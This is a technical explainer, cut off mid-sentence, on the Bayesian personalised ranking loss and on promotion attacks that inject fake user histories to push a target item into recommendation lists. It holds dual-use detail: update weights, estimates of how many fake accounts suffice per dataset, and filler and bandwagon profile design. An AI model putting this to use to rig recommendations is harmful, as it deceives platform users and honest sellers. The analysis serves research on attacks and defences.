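# Bayesian personalised ranking loss as an attack objective: how pairwise training lets an attacker promote items

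## Recommenders, implicit feedback and the BPR loss

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue (films, products, songs) separately for each user and displays the top of the ranking. Most recommenders learn from a record of past behaviour, so anyone who can add entries to that record has some influence over what other people see. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), introduced in 2009 by researchers at the University of Hildesheim, is one of the most common rules for turning such a record into a ranking. It trains a model on pairs of items so that, for a given user, an item the user has chosen scores higher than one the user has not. A seller who wants a product recommended to more people can try to exploit this by adding entries that cause training to raise the product's score above those of other items.

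### Implicit feedback and matrix factorisation

Star ratings are scarce because people have to make an effort to give them, while any server log collects clicks, purchases and viewing times. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012, the date of the online copy) starts from this observation. Such behaviour is called implicit feedback, and it shows what a user chose but not what the user dislikes. For example, an imaginary shop with four customers and five products might hold the following record, where 1 marks a purchase.

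| | Tent | Stove | Boots | Novel | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Carla | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | | 1 | 1 | | |

Ana's three empty cells could mean different things. She may have no interest in the novel, but she may want boots and not have bought them yet. The table looks the same in both cases, and the purpose of a recommender is to find the items she wants but has not bought.

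Matrix factorisation, the model behind much of the BPR literature, fills in the empty cells by giving every user and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $s_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i$. Because the embeddings have far fewer numbers than the table has cells, the model cannot memorise each cell, and users with similar purchases end up with similar embeddings. A purchase by one user therefore raises the item's score for similar users.

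Suppose training gives Ana the embedding (1.0, 0.2), the tent (0.9, 0.1), the boots (0.8, 0.1), the stove (0.7, 0.0), the lamp (0.2, 0.8) and the novel (0.1, 0.9). Her scores are then 0.92 for the tent, 0.82 for the boots, 0.70 for the stove, 0.36 for the lamp and 0.28 for the novel. The shop excludes what she already owns and recommends the boots. This is sensible because Ben and Dev each share a purchase with her and both bought boots.

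Before BPR, the usual way to choose those numbers was pointwise training, which fits the model to output 1 for every filled cell and 0 for every empty one. Rendle and colleagues objected that every item the system will later have to rank sits in an empty cell, so pointwise training labels all of them 0. A model flexible enough to fit the table exactly would give Ana's boots, lamp and novel the same score and could not rank them. They argued that pointwise methods produce rankings only because of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops the model from fitting the table too closely.

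### From pairs of items to a loss

BPR replaces the cells with triples. Each triple consists of a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has interacted with (the positive) and an item $j$ that the user has not (the negative):

$$D = \{(u,i,j) : i \in I_u^+,\; j \in I \setminus I_u^+\}$$

Here $I$ is the catalogue and $I_u^+$ is the set of items in user $u$'s history. Ana supplies 2 × 3 = 6 triples, including (Ana, tent, boots), and the whole shop supplies 24. The working assumption is that a user prefers every observed item to every unobserved one. $D$ contains no comparison between two items Ana bought, or between two she did not buy. The second omission is useful because the system must later rank items she has not bought, such as boots and novel, and training has not treated them as equal.

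The "Bayesian" in the name refers to the derivation. Write $\Theta$ for all the model's parameters and $>_u$ for user $u$'s true order of preference, which nobody observes in full. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\Theta \mid >_u) \;\propto\; p(>_u \mid \Theta)\, p(\Theta)$$

and the best parameters are those that maximise the left-hand side, the posterior probability. To get a usable expression for the likelihood $p(>_u \mid \Theta)$, Rendle and colleagues assumed that users act independently of one another and that the order of each pair of items is independent of the order of every other pair. The likelihood for all users then becomes a single product over triples, and for each factor they used the logistic sigmoid of the score gap:

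$$\prod_{(u,i,j)\in D} \sigma(x_{uij}), \qquad x_{uij} = s_{ui} - s_{uj}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probability that the user prefers $i$ is 0.5 when the score gap is zero, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. The pairs are not truly independent, because someone who prefers tents to boots and boots to novels should also prefer tents to novels. This ordering still holds in the model because all three gaps come from the same three scores.

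The prior $p(\Theta)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero. With variance $v$, its logarithm is $-\lVert\Theta\rVert^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, so a penalty with weight $\lambda = 1/(2v)$ does the same job. Taking the logarithm of the posterior turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BPR} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)\in D} \ln \sigma(s_{ui} - s_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

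Any model that assigns a score to each user-item pair can supply $s_{ui}$, not only matrix factorisation. Rendle and colleagues also applied the loss to a nearest-neighbour recommender.

The loss is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), an older measure of ranking quality. For one user, AUC is the share of (observed, unobserved) pairs that the model puts in the right order. With the scores above, Ana's stove falls below the boots and the other five pairs are right, so her AUC is 5/6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUC counts each pair with a step function, which is 1 if the gap is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. BPR replaces it with the smooth function $\ln\sigma$.

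AUC and BPR also ignore where in the list a pair of items stands. Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting BPR*, identify this as the weakness of pairwise losses compared with listwise ones, which evaluate a user's whole ranking at once and can give the top places more weight. This matters to an attacker because moving an item from 3,000th place to 2,000th corrects a thousand pairs but still leaves the item too low to be recommended.

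### The gradient and training on sampled triples

To train the model, one needs the slope of $\ln\sigma$ with respect to the score gap:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln\sigma(x) = 1-\sigma(x) = \frac{e^{-x}}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. For a single triple, a step of size $\alpha$ that improves the criterion is

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma(x_{uij}))\,\frac{\partial x_{uij}}{\partial\Theta} - \lambda\Theta\right]$$

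where $\lambda$ has absorbed a factor of 2 from the square.

The online copy of the 2009 paper has different signs. Its gradient has a minus sign in front of the sigmoid term, and its update rule adds the regularisation term instead of subtracting it. Both look like errors, and the second seems to follow from the first, because stepping against the misprinted gradient restores the sign of the sigmoid term but flips the sign of the regularisation term. As printed, the regularisation term would slightly enlarge the embeddings at each update, whereas a prior centred on zero should shrink them.

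For matrix factorisation, the gradient of the gap is $q_i - q_j$ for the user's embedding, $p_u$ for the positive item's embedding and $-p_u$ for the negative item's embedding. For the triple (Ana, tent, boots), the scores above give a gap of 0.10, so the factor $1-\sigma$ is 0.475. With a step size of 0.1 and no regularisation, one update moves the tent's embedding from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.948, 0.110), towards Ana's, and the boots' embedding from (0.8, 0.1) to about (0.753, 0.091), away from hers. Ana's own embedding barely changes, and the gap doubles to 0.20. If an attacker wants to promote the positive item, the same update raises its score. The update also lowers the boots' score for Ana from 0.82 to 0.77, although boots were the best recommendation available. Other triples, from Ben and Dev, have to raise the boots' score again.

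Real datasets have too many triples to visit them all. In the original paper, the dataset from the online shop Rossmann had 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers over 4,000 products, which gives nearly 1.7 billion triples. Rendle and colleagues drew triples at random, uniformly and with replacement. Going through the data user by user performed badly in their test because it produces long runs of updates on the same user and item. With random draws, they found that training usually converged after a number of steps proportional to the number of recorded interactions, a small fraction of all triples. The resulting rankings were good for their time. On a sample of Netflix data, matrix factorisation with embeddings of 8 numbers, trained with BPR, roughly matched the AUC of the same model with embeddings of 128 numbers, trained by weighted least squares.

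The rule for picking $j$, known as negative sampling, matters a good deal. With uniform draws, most negatives soon become easy, scoring far below the positive. At a gap of 5, the factor $1-\sigma$ is 0.007 and the step changes almost nothing. The inventors of BPR later proposed an adaptive sampler that uses the model's current state to find harder negatives. Milogradskii and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-20M, a standard set of film ratings, and on the Million Song Dataset. They used NDCG@100, which measures the quality of the top 100 places and gives more credit for hits near the top. Adaptive sampling raised the score from 0.388 to 0.401 on the films and from 0.313 to 0.329 on the songs. On the films it also cut training from 350 passes through the data to 85.

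The same study shows that BPR's performance depends on its implementation. Popular libraries differ in their optimisers, in whether they add a bias term for each item, and in whether they use one regularisation weight or, as in the original, three (for users, positive items and negative items). Some implementations performed up to 50% worse than the original. The better number of weights also depended on the dataset. In models without item biases, three weights beat a single shared one on the films (0.388 against 0.367) but lost to it on the songs (0.280 against 0.312). After careful tuning, BPR beat Mult-VAE, a neural recommender, by 10% on the Million Song Dataset. An attack may well do better or worse against one library's version of BPR than against another's.

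Milogradskii and colleagues counted 6,624 citations of the original paper by May 2024, and more recent work still treats the loss as the default. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) describes BPR as the standard objective for models that learn from implicit feedback, and *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) calls it "a widely adopted objective". *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that graph-based recommenders, which pass information along the links between users and items, often minimise BPR with extra terms.

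BPR is no longer the newest choice. *Correct and Weight* (2026) lists it as the conventional pairwise baseline and calls softmax-family losses, which compare a positive item with many others at once, "state of the art". According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), research on correcting recommenders' bias towards popular items still relies mostly on pointwise or pairwise losses. These observations cover only research papers, and citation counts are poor evidence of how many commercial platforms train with BPR.

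### What the loss takes on trust

BPR has no term for the reliability of a record. If the log pairs an account with an item, BPR treats the account's owner as preferring that item to every item they have not interacted with, whether the account belongs to an ordinary customer, a shared household, or someone paid to click. Rendle and colleagues stated that missing records mix real dislike with purchases that have not happened yet, but any missing record can still supply the negative in a training triple.

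An account holder therefore controls a block of training examples. A history of $n$ items in a catalogue of $m$ yields $n(m-n)$ triples. In the Netflix sample of 10,000 users and 5,000 films, the average history held about 57 films, and a history of that length yields 57 × 4,943, or roughly 282,000 triples. Each film in the history is the preferred item in 4,943 of them. Since the sampler draws uniformly from all triples, an account's share of the training steps grows almost in proportion to the length of its history. The assumption that users act independently also increases the vulnerability. Each account contributes its own factors to the likelihood, and no part of the formula compares accounts, so a hundred accounts with similar histories count as a hundred independent users.

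### The promotion attack

The idea of exploiting this kind of trust is older than BPR. In 2004 Lam and Riedl, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied producers who lie to a recommender so that it suggests their products more often than those of competitors. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) survey 48 papers on attacks and 46 on defences. They distinguish attacks that degrade a system's recommendations in general from targeted attacks that promote or demote particular items, for all users or for a chosen group. In a promotion attack, the attacker picks a target item and tries to place it in the top $K$ recommendations of as many genuine users as possible. To enter a user's list, the target must outscore its competitor, the item currently in last place.

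The most heavily studied way to promote an item is to inject fake interactions. The attacker opens accounts and gives each one a history that contains the target and some other items, known as fillers. This is called data poisoning, and it works wherever the recommender trains on user behaviour. In federated recommenders, users' devices compute training updates locally and send them to a server, so an attacker who controls some devices can send forged updates. Wang and colleagues consider forging updates mostly infeasible against a centralised system. An attacker can also alter an item's content. Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, showed that merchants can doctor product images to raise an item's rank in recommenders that use images to place new items with no history, and that common defences, including adversarial training, did not remove the danger.

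Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, they see the full training data and the victim model, meaning the recommender under attack. More often the victim is a black box, so the attacker trains a surrogate model on any data they can collect and hopes that an attack on the surrogate also works on the victim. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a typical version. It assumes the attacker can access some of the training data, because recommenders are open by nature, but can inject only a limited number of profiles with a few interactions each.

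An attacker's budget is usually a number of fake users, which papers often set at 1% of the user base. Wang and colleagues consider that expensive and think research tends to overestimate attackers' resources. In the Netflix sample, 1% would be 100 accounts. Every film in that sample had at least 10 viewers, so for the least popular films the fakes would outnumber genuine viewers ten to one. On a platform with 50 million users, 1% is half a million accounts, which the attacker would have to create and operate without the platform noticing. A result at 1% on a small academic dataset therefore does not show that the same attack is affordable on a large platform.

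The standard measure of success is the target hit ratio at $K$, which some papers call the exposure rate:

$$HR@K(t) = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u\in U_t} \mathbf{1}\left[t \in L_K(u)\right]$$

where $L_K(u)$ is the list of the top $K$ recommendations for user $u$, and $U_t$ is the set of genuine users who have not yet interacted with the target $t$. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation* uses this definition. Wang and colleagues divide by all users and average over several target items. For an obscure target the two come to nearly the same number, but for an item that half the users already own the second version cannot exceed 50% if the recommender leaves out items that people have. As a reference point, an item in a random position among 5,000 has a hit ratio of 0.2% at $K = 10$.

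Other measures include NDCG, which also rewards a higher position in the list, and prediction shift, the average increase in the target's predicted score. Prediction shift can mislead for top-$K$ lists because a target's score may rise substantially and still be lower than those of competing items.

The first attacks were designed by hand. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) describes the common ones for systems with ratings. In a random attack, each fake profile gives the target item the highest rating and gives randomly chosen filler items ratings around the average of the whole dataset. The average attack differs only in using each filler item's own average rating. A bandwagon attack also gives top ratings to some of the most popular items, so that the fake profile overlaps with the histories of many real users.

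Implicit feedback has no ratings to forge, so the random and average attacks become identical, with each fake profile containing the target item and random fillers. The bandwagon attack adds a few popular items to that mix. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the model, so they are natural baselines for attacks that compute their fake histories. Wang and colleagues note that because the strategy is fixed in advance, defenders who know the pattern can detect the profiles.

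## How fake interactions raise an item under BPR training

Hand-designed attacks can raise a target item in the recommendation lists of users who have no connection with the attacker, because the model uses the same embedding of the item for every user. Training updates that embedding whenever the sampler draws a triple containing the item, and the update rule is the same for fake and genuine accounts.

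### The weight on a contradicted triple

Each BPR update moves the positive item's vector $q_i$ in the direction of the user's vector $p_u$ and the negative item's vector $q_j$ in the opposite direction. Without regularisation, it adds $\alpha w\,p_u$ to $q_i$, subtracts the same amount from $q_j$ and adds $\alpha w\,(q_i - q_j)$ to $p_u$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $w = 1-\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})$. The vector of an item that is often the positive therefore keeps growing in the direction of its users' vectors, even after it reaches them.

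Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, derived the same movements for sequential recommenders, in which a neural encoder computes the user's embedding from their ordered history. They add that binary cross-entropy, a pointwise loss, moves items in the same directions. BPR differs in its weight, which depends only on the gap between the two items' scores.

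At a gap of −4 the weight is 0.98, at −2 it is 0.88, at 0 it is 0.5 and at 4 it is 0.02. The weight is therefore close to 1 when the model scores the negative item well above the positive one, and close to 0 when it scores the positive item well above the negative one. This is sensible for honest data, since a purchase the model already predicted adds little information, but it also helps the attacker. An obscure target scores low for almost everyone, so a fake triple that puts it above a well-liked item gets nearly full weight. If the users' embeddings have equal length, a fake triple at a gap of −4 moves its positive item about 55 times as far as a genuine triple at a gap of 4.

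The same rule applies to a real customer whose tastes have changed. If someone with ten camping purchases buys a first novel, the model scores the resulting triple much like a forged one. Some defences use losses that give less weight to triples the model scores as unlikely, so they risk discounting real purchases like this one too.

Since $w$ never exceeds 1, one triple can move the target item's embedding by at most $\alpha\lVert p_u\rVert$. A squared-error loss has no such limit, because its steps grow in proportion to the error. To move the embedding a long way under BPR, an attacker needs many triples, or fake users whose embeddings have large norms.

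Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions*, argue that when two users have similar tastes, the more active one ends up with the longer embedding and so has more influence on the items in their history. If so, an account with a long history moves the target more in each update and also takes up a larger share of the training steps. Their update equations omit $w$, however, so they count every draw at full strength. The signs are also reversed as printed. Omitting $w$ is tolerable at the start of training, when all the weights are about 0.5, but later it hides the difference between a triple that the model ranks wrongly and one that it has already learned.

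A still simpler model shows the ceiling in isolation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, analyse a system with a single item that each user either likes ($r=1$) or dislikes ($r=-1$). The item's embedding starts as the average of $r u$ over all users, where $u$ is a user's embedding. If $n$ genuine users have produced the embedding $v$ and $n'$ fake users join them, the poisoned embedding is

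$$v' = \frac{n}{n+n'}\,v + \frac{1}{n+n'}\sum_{\text{fake}} r'u'$$

Each fake user counts equally in the average, and the analysis caps the size of every coordinate of a fake embedding. The attacker's influence therefore depends on how many fake users there are and how large their embeddings can be. The loss in this model is linear, so the weight is always 1, and there are no negative items to push the target down. The model also lets the attacker choose the fake embeddings directly, whereas in an ordinary recommender the attacker chooses only each fake account's interaction history, and training determines its embedding.

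### From the fake account to genuine users

Suppose the sampler draws a triple in which a fake user $f$ has the target $t$ as the positive item. The target moves by $\alpha w\,p_f$, and a genuine user $g$, who has no part in the triple, sees the target's score change by

$$\Delta s_{gt} = \alpha\, w\,(p_f \cdot p_g)$$

The change is large if the two embeddings point the same way, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposite directions. So the attacker uses filler items to move the fake user's embedding near those of the people who should see the target. Each triple with a filler as the positive moves $p_f$ towards that filler's embedding. Genuine users who chose the same items have received the same kind of updates, so the fake user ends up close to them.

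In the imaginary shop, the novel's publisher might open an account and record purchases of the novel and two fillers, the tent and the boots. After some training, the account's embedding might be (0.9, 0.1), close to Ana's (1.0, 0.2). The sampler then draws the triple (fake user, novel, stove). For the fake user, the novel scores 0.18 and the stove 0.63, so the gap is −0.45 and the weight is 0.61. With a step size of 0.1, the novel moves from (0.1, 0.9) to about (0.155, 0.906), and its score for Ana rises from 0.28 to 0.34. Carla already owns the novel, and if her embedding is (0.1, 1.0), her score for it rises by only 0.01. If nothing else moved, eleven such updates would lift the novel above the boots, which are Ana's best recommendation at 0.82.

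Training can also satisfy a fake triple without helping the attacker, because the update moves the fake user towards the target as well as the target towards the fake user. If the account's history contained only the target, nothing would hold $p_f$ in place. It would turn towards $q_t$, the target would then grow mostly along its existing direction, and Ana's score for it would hardly change. Once the fake user's gap was wide, the weight would fall to nearly zero and the pull would stop. Fillers prevent this by tying the account to genuine users' tastes. With 50 fillers in the history and one training triple per interaction, the account produces 50 such triples for every one that draws it towards the target.

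Attacks built for a different kind of recommender give this account some indirect support. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) presents a method for computing fake users to attack systems that recommend what similar users, or users of similar items, have chosen. Such systems need not learn embeddings. The paper reports that the same fake users also work against matrix factorisation trained with BPR and against a neural recommender. One would expect this if the attack depends on resemblance between histories, because both kinds of recommender turn resemblance into recommendations. However, the transfer does not show that the embeddings moved in the way described above.

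### Pull against push

Genuine users' interactions counteract the attack. Whenever the sampler pairs an item from a genuine user's history with the target as the negative, the update lowers the target's score for that user. The update is again weighted by $1-\sigma$ of the gap, so it is close to zero when the target scores far below the items that the user chose, and it grows only as the target's score rises.

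A small example makes the balance exact. Let the genuine user and the fake user share one embedding of length 1, so that any movement along it changes the target's score equally for both. The competitor is an item from the genuine user's history, with a score of 1. The negative item in the fake triple scores 0. Only the target moves, and there is no regularisation. If the target's score is $s$, a fake pull raises it by $\alpha\,(1-\sigma(s))$ and a genuine push lowers it by $\alpha\,(1-\sigma(1-s))$. With $a$ pulls for every push, the two cancel when

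$$a = \frac{1-\sigma(1-s)}{1-\sigma(s)} = \frac{1+e^{s}}{1+e^{1-s}}$$

The target draws level with the competitor at $s=1$, where $a = (1+e)/2 \approx 1.86$. Other scores need other ratios.

| Target's score | Weight of a fake pull | Weight of a genuine push | Pulls per push at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
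| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 6.13 |

A target at the bottom of the ranking is easy to move because pulls, which raise its score, have nearly full weight, and pushes, which lower it, have almost none. The target becomes harder to move as it rises. Leading the competitor by one point takes more than three times as many pulls as drawing level with it, but a promotion attack gains nothing from a big lead.

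### Sparse data leaves the target with few pushes

Suppose that training makes one pass through the recorded interactions and draws one negative item uniformly for each. The target is then drawn as a negative, and pushed down, about as many times as there are interactions per item. *FedRecAttack* (2022) reports 6,040 users, 3,706 films and 1,000,209 interactions for MovieLens-1M, which gives about 270 pushes per pass. If the attacker adds 1% more users, all fake, who each interact with the target once, the target gets 60 pulls. The Amazon phone data in *PipAttack* (2021) are much sparser, with 103,593 ratings by 13,174 users on 5,970 products. With the same 1% increase in users, the target there gets about 17 pushes and 132 pulls.

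The table below applies these counts to the example above and to three more datasets: MovieLens-100K and Steam-200K (video-game records), both with sizes from *FedRecAttack*, and Amazon-Book, with sizes from *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*. This is a rough calculation for illustration, not a published result. The resting score is the value of $s$ at which pulls and pushes cancel, and the competitor still scores 1.

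| Dataset | Pushes per pass | Pulls from 1% fake users | Pulls per push | Resting score | Fake users needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 59 | 9 | 0.15 | −1.06 | 111 (11.8%) |
| MovieLens-1M | 270 | 60 | 0.22 | −0.73 | 502 (8.3%) |
| Steam-200K | 22 | 38 | 1.70 | 0.93 | 42 (1.1%) |
| Amazon phone products | 17 | 132 | 7.6 | 2.19 | 33 (0.25%) |
| Amazon-Book | 30 | 1,391 | 47 | 3.89 | 55 (0.04%) |

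The ratio of pulls to pushes is the share of fake users divided by the data's density, which is the fraction of user-item cells that contain an interaction. MovieLens-1M has a density of 4.5%, so a 1% attack gives 0.01/0.045, or about 0.22. The number of fake accounts needed for pulls to equal pushes depends only on how many interactions the average item has, so a budget expressed as a percentage of users does not show this number on its own. Amazon-Book has more than twenty times as many users as MovieLens-1M, yet by this estimate the attacker needs about a ninth as many accounts.

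The estimate is crude, with errors in both directions. The largest probably comes from giving everyone the same embedding. Real users' embeddings vary, and a push from someone whose embedding is at right angles to Ana's doesn't change Ana's score. If only a tenth of MovieLens-1M users resembled the fake accounts and the rest were at right angles to them, the attack would face 27 relevant pushes instead of 270. Its 60 pulls would then give a ratio of 2.2, which is above 1.86, though the target would reach only that tenth of the users. The example also uses a strong competitor, whereas the target really competes with items the user has not chosen, which tend to score lower. The target's real buyers also supply pulls that the table ignores.

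The example also leaves out effects that make the attack harder. The fake user's embedding can move towards the target's, which fits part of the false preference without changing the target, and regularisation shrinks the target's embedding. Fake users start with random embeddings, so at first they pull the target in random directions. The example also fixes the competitor's score at 1, whereas a model that trains for a long time tends to widen the gaps between scores.

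*IndirectAD* (2025) provides one outside check on the estimate, reporting gains in the target's exposure with fake users making up only 0.05% of the user base. On MovieLens-1M that would be three accounts, far too few to overcome 270 pushes by the estimate. On Amazon-Book it would be about 70, more than the estimated requirement of 55. Success with such a small budget is therefore less surprising on a large, sparse catalogue, even before allowing for a cleverer choice of fake histories.

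Dense data also protected recommenders in experiments, though none of the models tested was trained with BPR. In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) ran six hand-designed attacks on two nearest-neighbour recommenders and an SVD-type matrix factorisation model, using sub-samples of three datasets. They then fitted a regression to explain the change in the target's hit ratio from properties of the data. Six properties accounted for more than 65% of the variation in every combination of dataset, attack and model. Attacks were less effective on denser data and on larger user-item tables. They were more effective when there were more users per item, which Deldjoo and colleagues attribute to the target having fewer items to overcome. The pull-and-push estimate does not include this effect, since at a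 fixed percentage of fake users it depends only on density.

*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) tested BPR itself, training matrix factorisation on sub-samples of MovieLens-1M. Denser data again reduced the damage. But the study perturbed the learned embeddings directly and injected no fake users, so it measures how fragile a trained model is, not how an attacker could reach it through the training data. It also disagrees with Deldjoo and colleagues about dataset size. Its perturbations did less harm on smaller datasets, while Deldjoo and colleagues' attacks did less harm on larger ones. The two studies agree on density, the only point on which the estimate makes a prediction.

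### Other ways of drawing negatives

The number of pushes depends on the sampler. Changing which items the sampler prefers can have a large effect, but drawing more negatives per interaction has little, because it multiplies pulls and pushes by the same factor. The analysis that follows is deduced from the update rule and is not backed by measurements.

If the sampler draws negatives in proportion to their popularity, an item serves as the negative about as often as it has interactions, fake ones included. Each fake user then adds one pull per pass and, on average, one push. The ratio of pulls to pushes cannot rise much above 1, so in the example the target rests at about 0.5 or lower however many accounts the attacker adds. On the Amazon phone data, a target with five genuine buyers would rest at 0.47 instead of 2.19, and a 1% attack that succeeded under uniform sampling would fail. On MovieLens-1M,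 the same sampler would help the attacker. An obscure film with ten genuine viewers would face 70 pushes during the attack instead of 270 and would rest at 0.38 instead of −0.73, which is closer to the competitor but still below it.

Adaptive sampling, which favours negatives that currently score high, has two opposite effects. A low-ranked target is seldom sampled as a negative, so it is rarely pushed down at first. As it climbs, it is sampled more often, and the pushes become more frequent just when each has the most weight. But the fake user's triples also get harder negatives, which strengthens the fake pull. If the fake triple's negative scores 1 instead of 0, the pull has a weight of 0.5 when the target draws level, and the required ratio falls from 1.86 to 1. Those triples also push the competitor down, which the example ignores. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strongly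 the sampler favours the top of the ranking, and it would take an experiment to find out.

### Why popular items share a direction

An attacker can also use a less selective method than imitating particular genuine users, because of how BPR arranges popular items. *Rethinking Popularity Bias* (the December 2025 analysis that also supplied the Amazon-Book counts) defines the popularity direction as the average embedding of the most popular items minus that of the least popular, for example the top and bottom 5%, scaled to length 1. In LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, trained on MovieLens-1M, the length of an item's embedding along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with the item's number of interactions.

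Early in training all scores are near zero, so every weight is about 0.5, and an item's total pull is roughly half the sum of the embeddings of the users who chose it. That sum equals the number of those users times their average embedding. If a film has thousands of viewers, they are a broad sample of the user base and their average embedding is close to that of all users, whereas the average of only twelve viewers could point in any direction. Popular items are therefore all pulled in the same direction, that of the average user, and the pull grows stronger with popularity.

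Negative draws are roughly constant per item under uniform sampling, and the proof sets them aside because they are small compared with the pulls on a popular item. Keeping them in shows what happens to the others. If the users who supply the pushes also average out to the typical user, an item's net movement in the first pass is

$$\Delta q_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\big(\mathrm{Pop}(i) - \overline{\mathrm{Pop}}\big)\,\bar p$$

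where $\mathrm{Pop}(i)$ is the item's number of interactions, $\overline{\mathrm{Pop}}$ is the average over all items and $\bar p$ is the average user embedding. On MovieLens-1M, a film with 2,000 viewers gets a net pull of 1,730 half-weight steps towards the average user, and a film with 20 viewers a net push of 250 away. (For a niche film the pulls do not really point along $\bar p$, but 20 pulls in any direction make little difference to 250 pushes.) Ren and colleagues saw the same split in their measurements on MovieLens-10M. Popular items had accumulated far more positive than negative gradient over training, and for unpopular items it was the other way round.

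Rendle and colleagues noticed the imbalance in 2009 as a numerical problem. They observed that an item that is often the positive would dominate the full gradient and force very small step sizes, which was one reason they trained on randomly drawn triples.

The argument assumes that the average user embedding is not zero after random initialisation and that its direction stays fairly stable early in training. This is plausible for a finite number of users, but the paper does not derive it. The argument also assumes that a popular item's audience is a representative sample of all users. Children's films and football games can be very popular without having such an audience. The measured correlation of 0.99 suggests that these exceptions had little effect on MovieLens-1M.

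By this formula, an attacker can use fake users to make an item more popular. In the Amazon phone data, where the average product has 17 interactions, 132 fake users move a product with 5 genuine buyers from the unpopular side well over to the popular side. In MovieLens-1M, where the average film has 270 interactions, 60 fake viewers leave an obscure film far below average. Once the target item's embedding has a large component along the popularity direction, the item's score rises for every user whose embedding points even partly in that direction, whatever their particular tastes.

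For this to work, the fake users' embeddings must lie near the average user's. Using popular items as fillers is an obvious way to achieve this, which is one reason for the bandwagon design. *FedRecAttack* includes a bandwagon baseline that takes 10% of its fillers from popular items and 90% from the rest. Some attacks on federated recommenders forge updates, without using fake histories, to make the target's embedding resemble those of popular items.

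The length of an item's embedding also affects its rank. Ren and colleagues point out that for a given user the ranking depends on $\lVert q_i\rVert\cos(p_u,q_i)$, the length of the item's embedding times the cosine of its angle to the user's embedding. An item with a long embedding can rank above one that fits the user's taste better but has a shorter embedding, and popular items have long embeddings.

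This geometry also appears under other losses. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained three models on three datasets with each of three losses: squared error, binary cross-entropy and BPR. They split each model's table of predicted user-item scores into singular vectors, which are independent patterns ordered by strength, and compared the strongest item pattern with the items' interaction counts. The cosine similarity was above 0.98 in every case and differed little between losses. An attacker would therefore probably find the popularity direction in a pointwise-trained model too. The weight given to each pair, $1-\sigma(\text{score gap})$, is more likely to be what distinguishes BPR.

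Lin and colleagues also found that the model learns the popularity pattern first, while finer patterns develop slowly and often have not converged by the end of training. The skew towards popular items is therefore strongest early on and shrinks with more training. Small embeddings make it worse because they can capture fewer patterns. On the Douban dataset, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions but took more than 99.7% of the recommendation slots under matrix factorisation. These findings suggest that an item made popular by fake interactions should gain most in models with small embeddings and short training, but Lin and colleagues did not study attacks.

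There is better evidence that the popularity direction affects which items people see. *Rethinking Popularity Bias* took trained models, froze the item embeddings and corrected each user's embedding along two directions, one for popularity and one for the user's own preferences. On Tmall, an online shopping dataset, the average popularity of the top ten recommendations fell by 34% for matrix factorisation and by between 21% and 47% for four other models. Accuracy improved in every case. The correction changes both directions at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of popularity, and the study did not inject fake users. Still, a recommender that relies less on the popularity component should also promote items less when fake interactions make them popular. Spreading out the item embeddings does not solve the problem by itself. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender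 Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) attributes the vulnerability of contrastive models to their more evenly spread embeddings.

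## The same formula as the attacker's objective

An attacker needs a way to compare sets of fake histories. The attacker wants to raise the target hit ratio, but this measure, like AUC, changes only in steps. It moves only when the target enters or leaves a user's list, so lifting the novel from 3,000th place to 12th in everyone's ranking leaves the top-10 hit ratio at zero, and the attacker can't use the measure's slope to find which small changes help. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) replaces the hit ratio with a smooth function of the scores that falls as the target climbs, and later attacks have done the same with other functions. The BPR loss is an obvious candidate for such a function.

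### Training loss and attack objective

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, wrote a promotion attack as one minimisation nested inside another:

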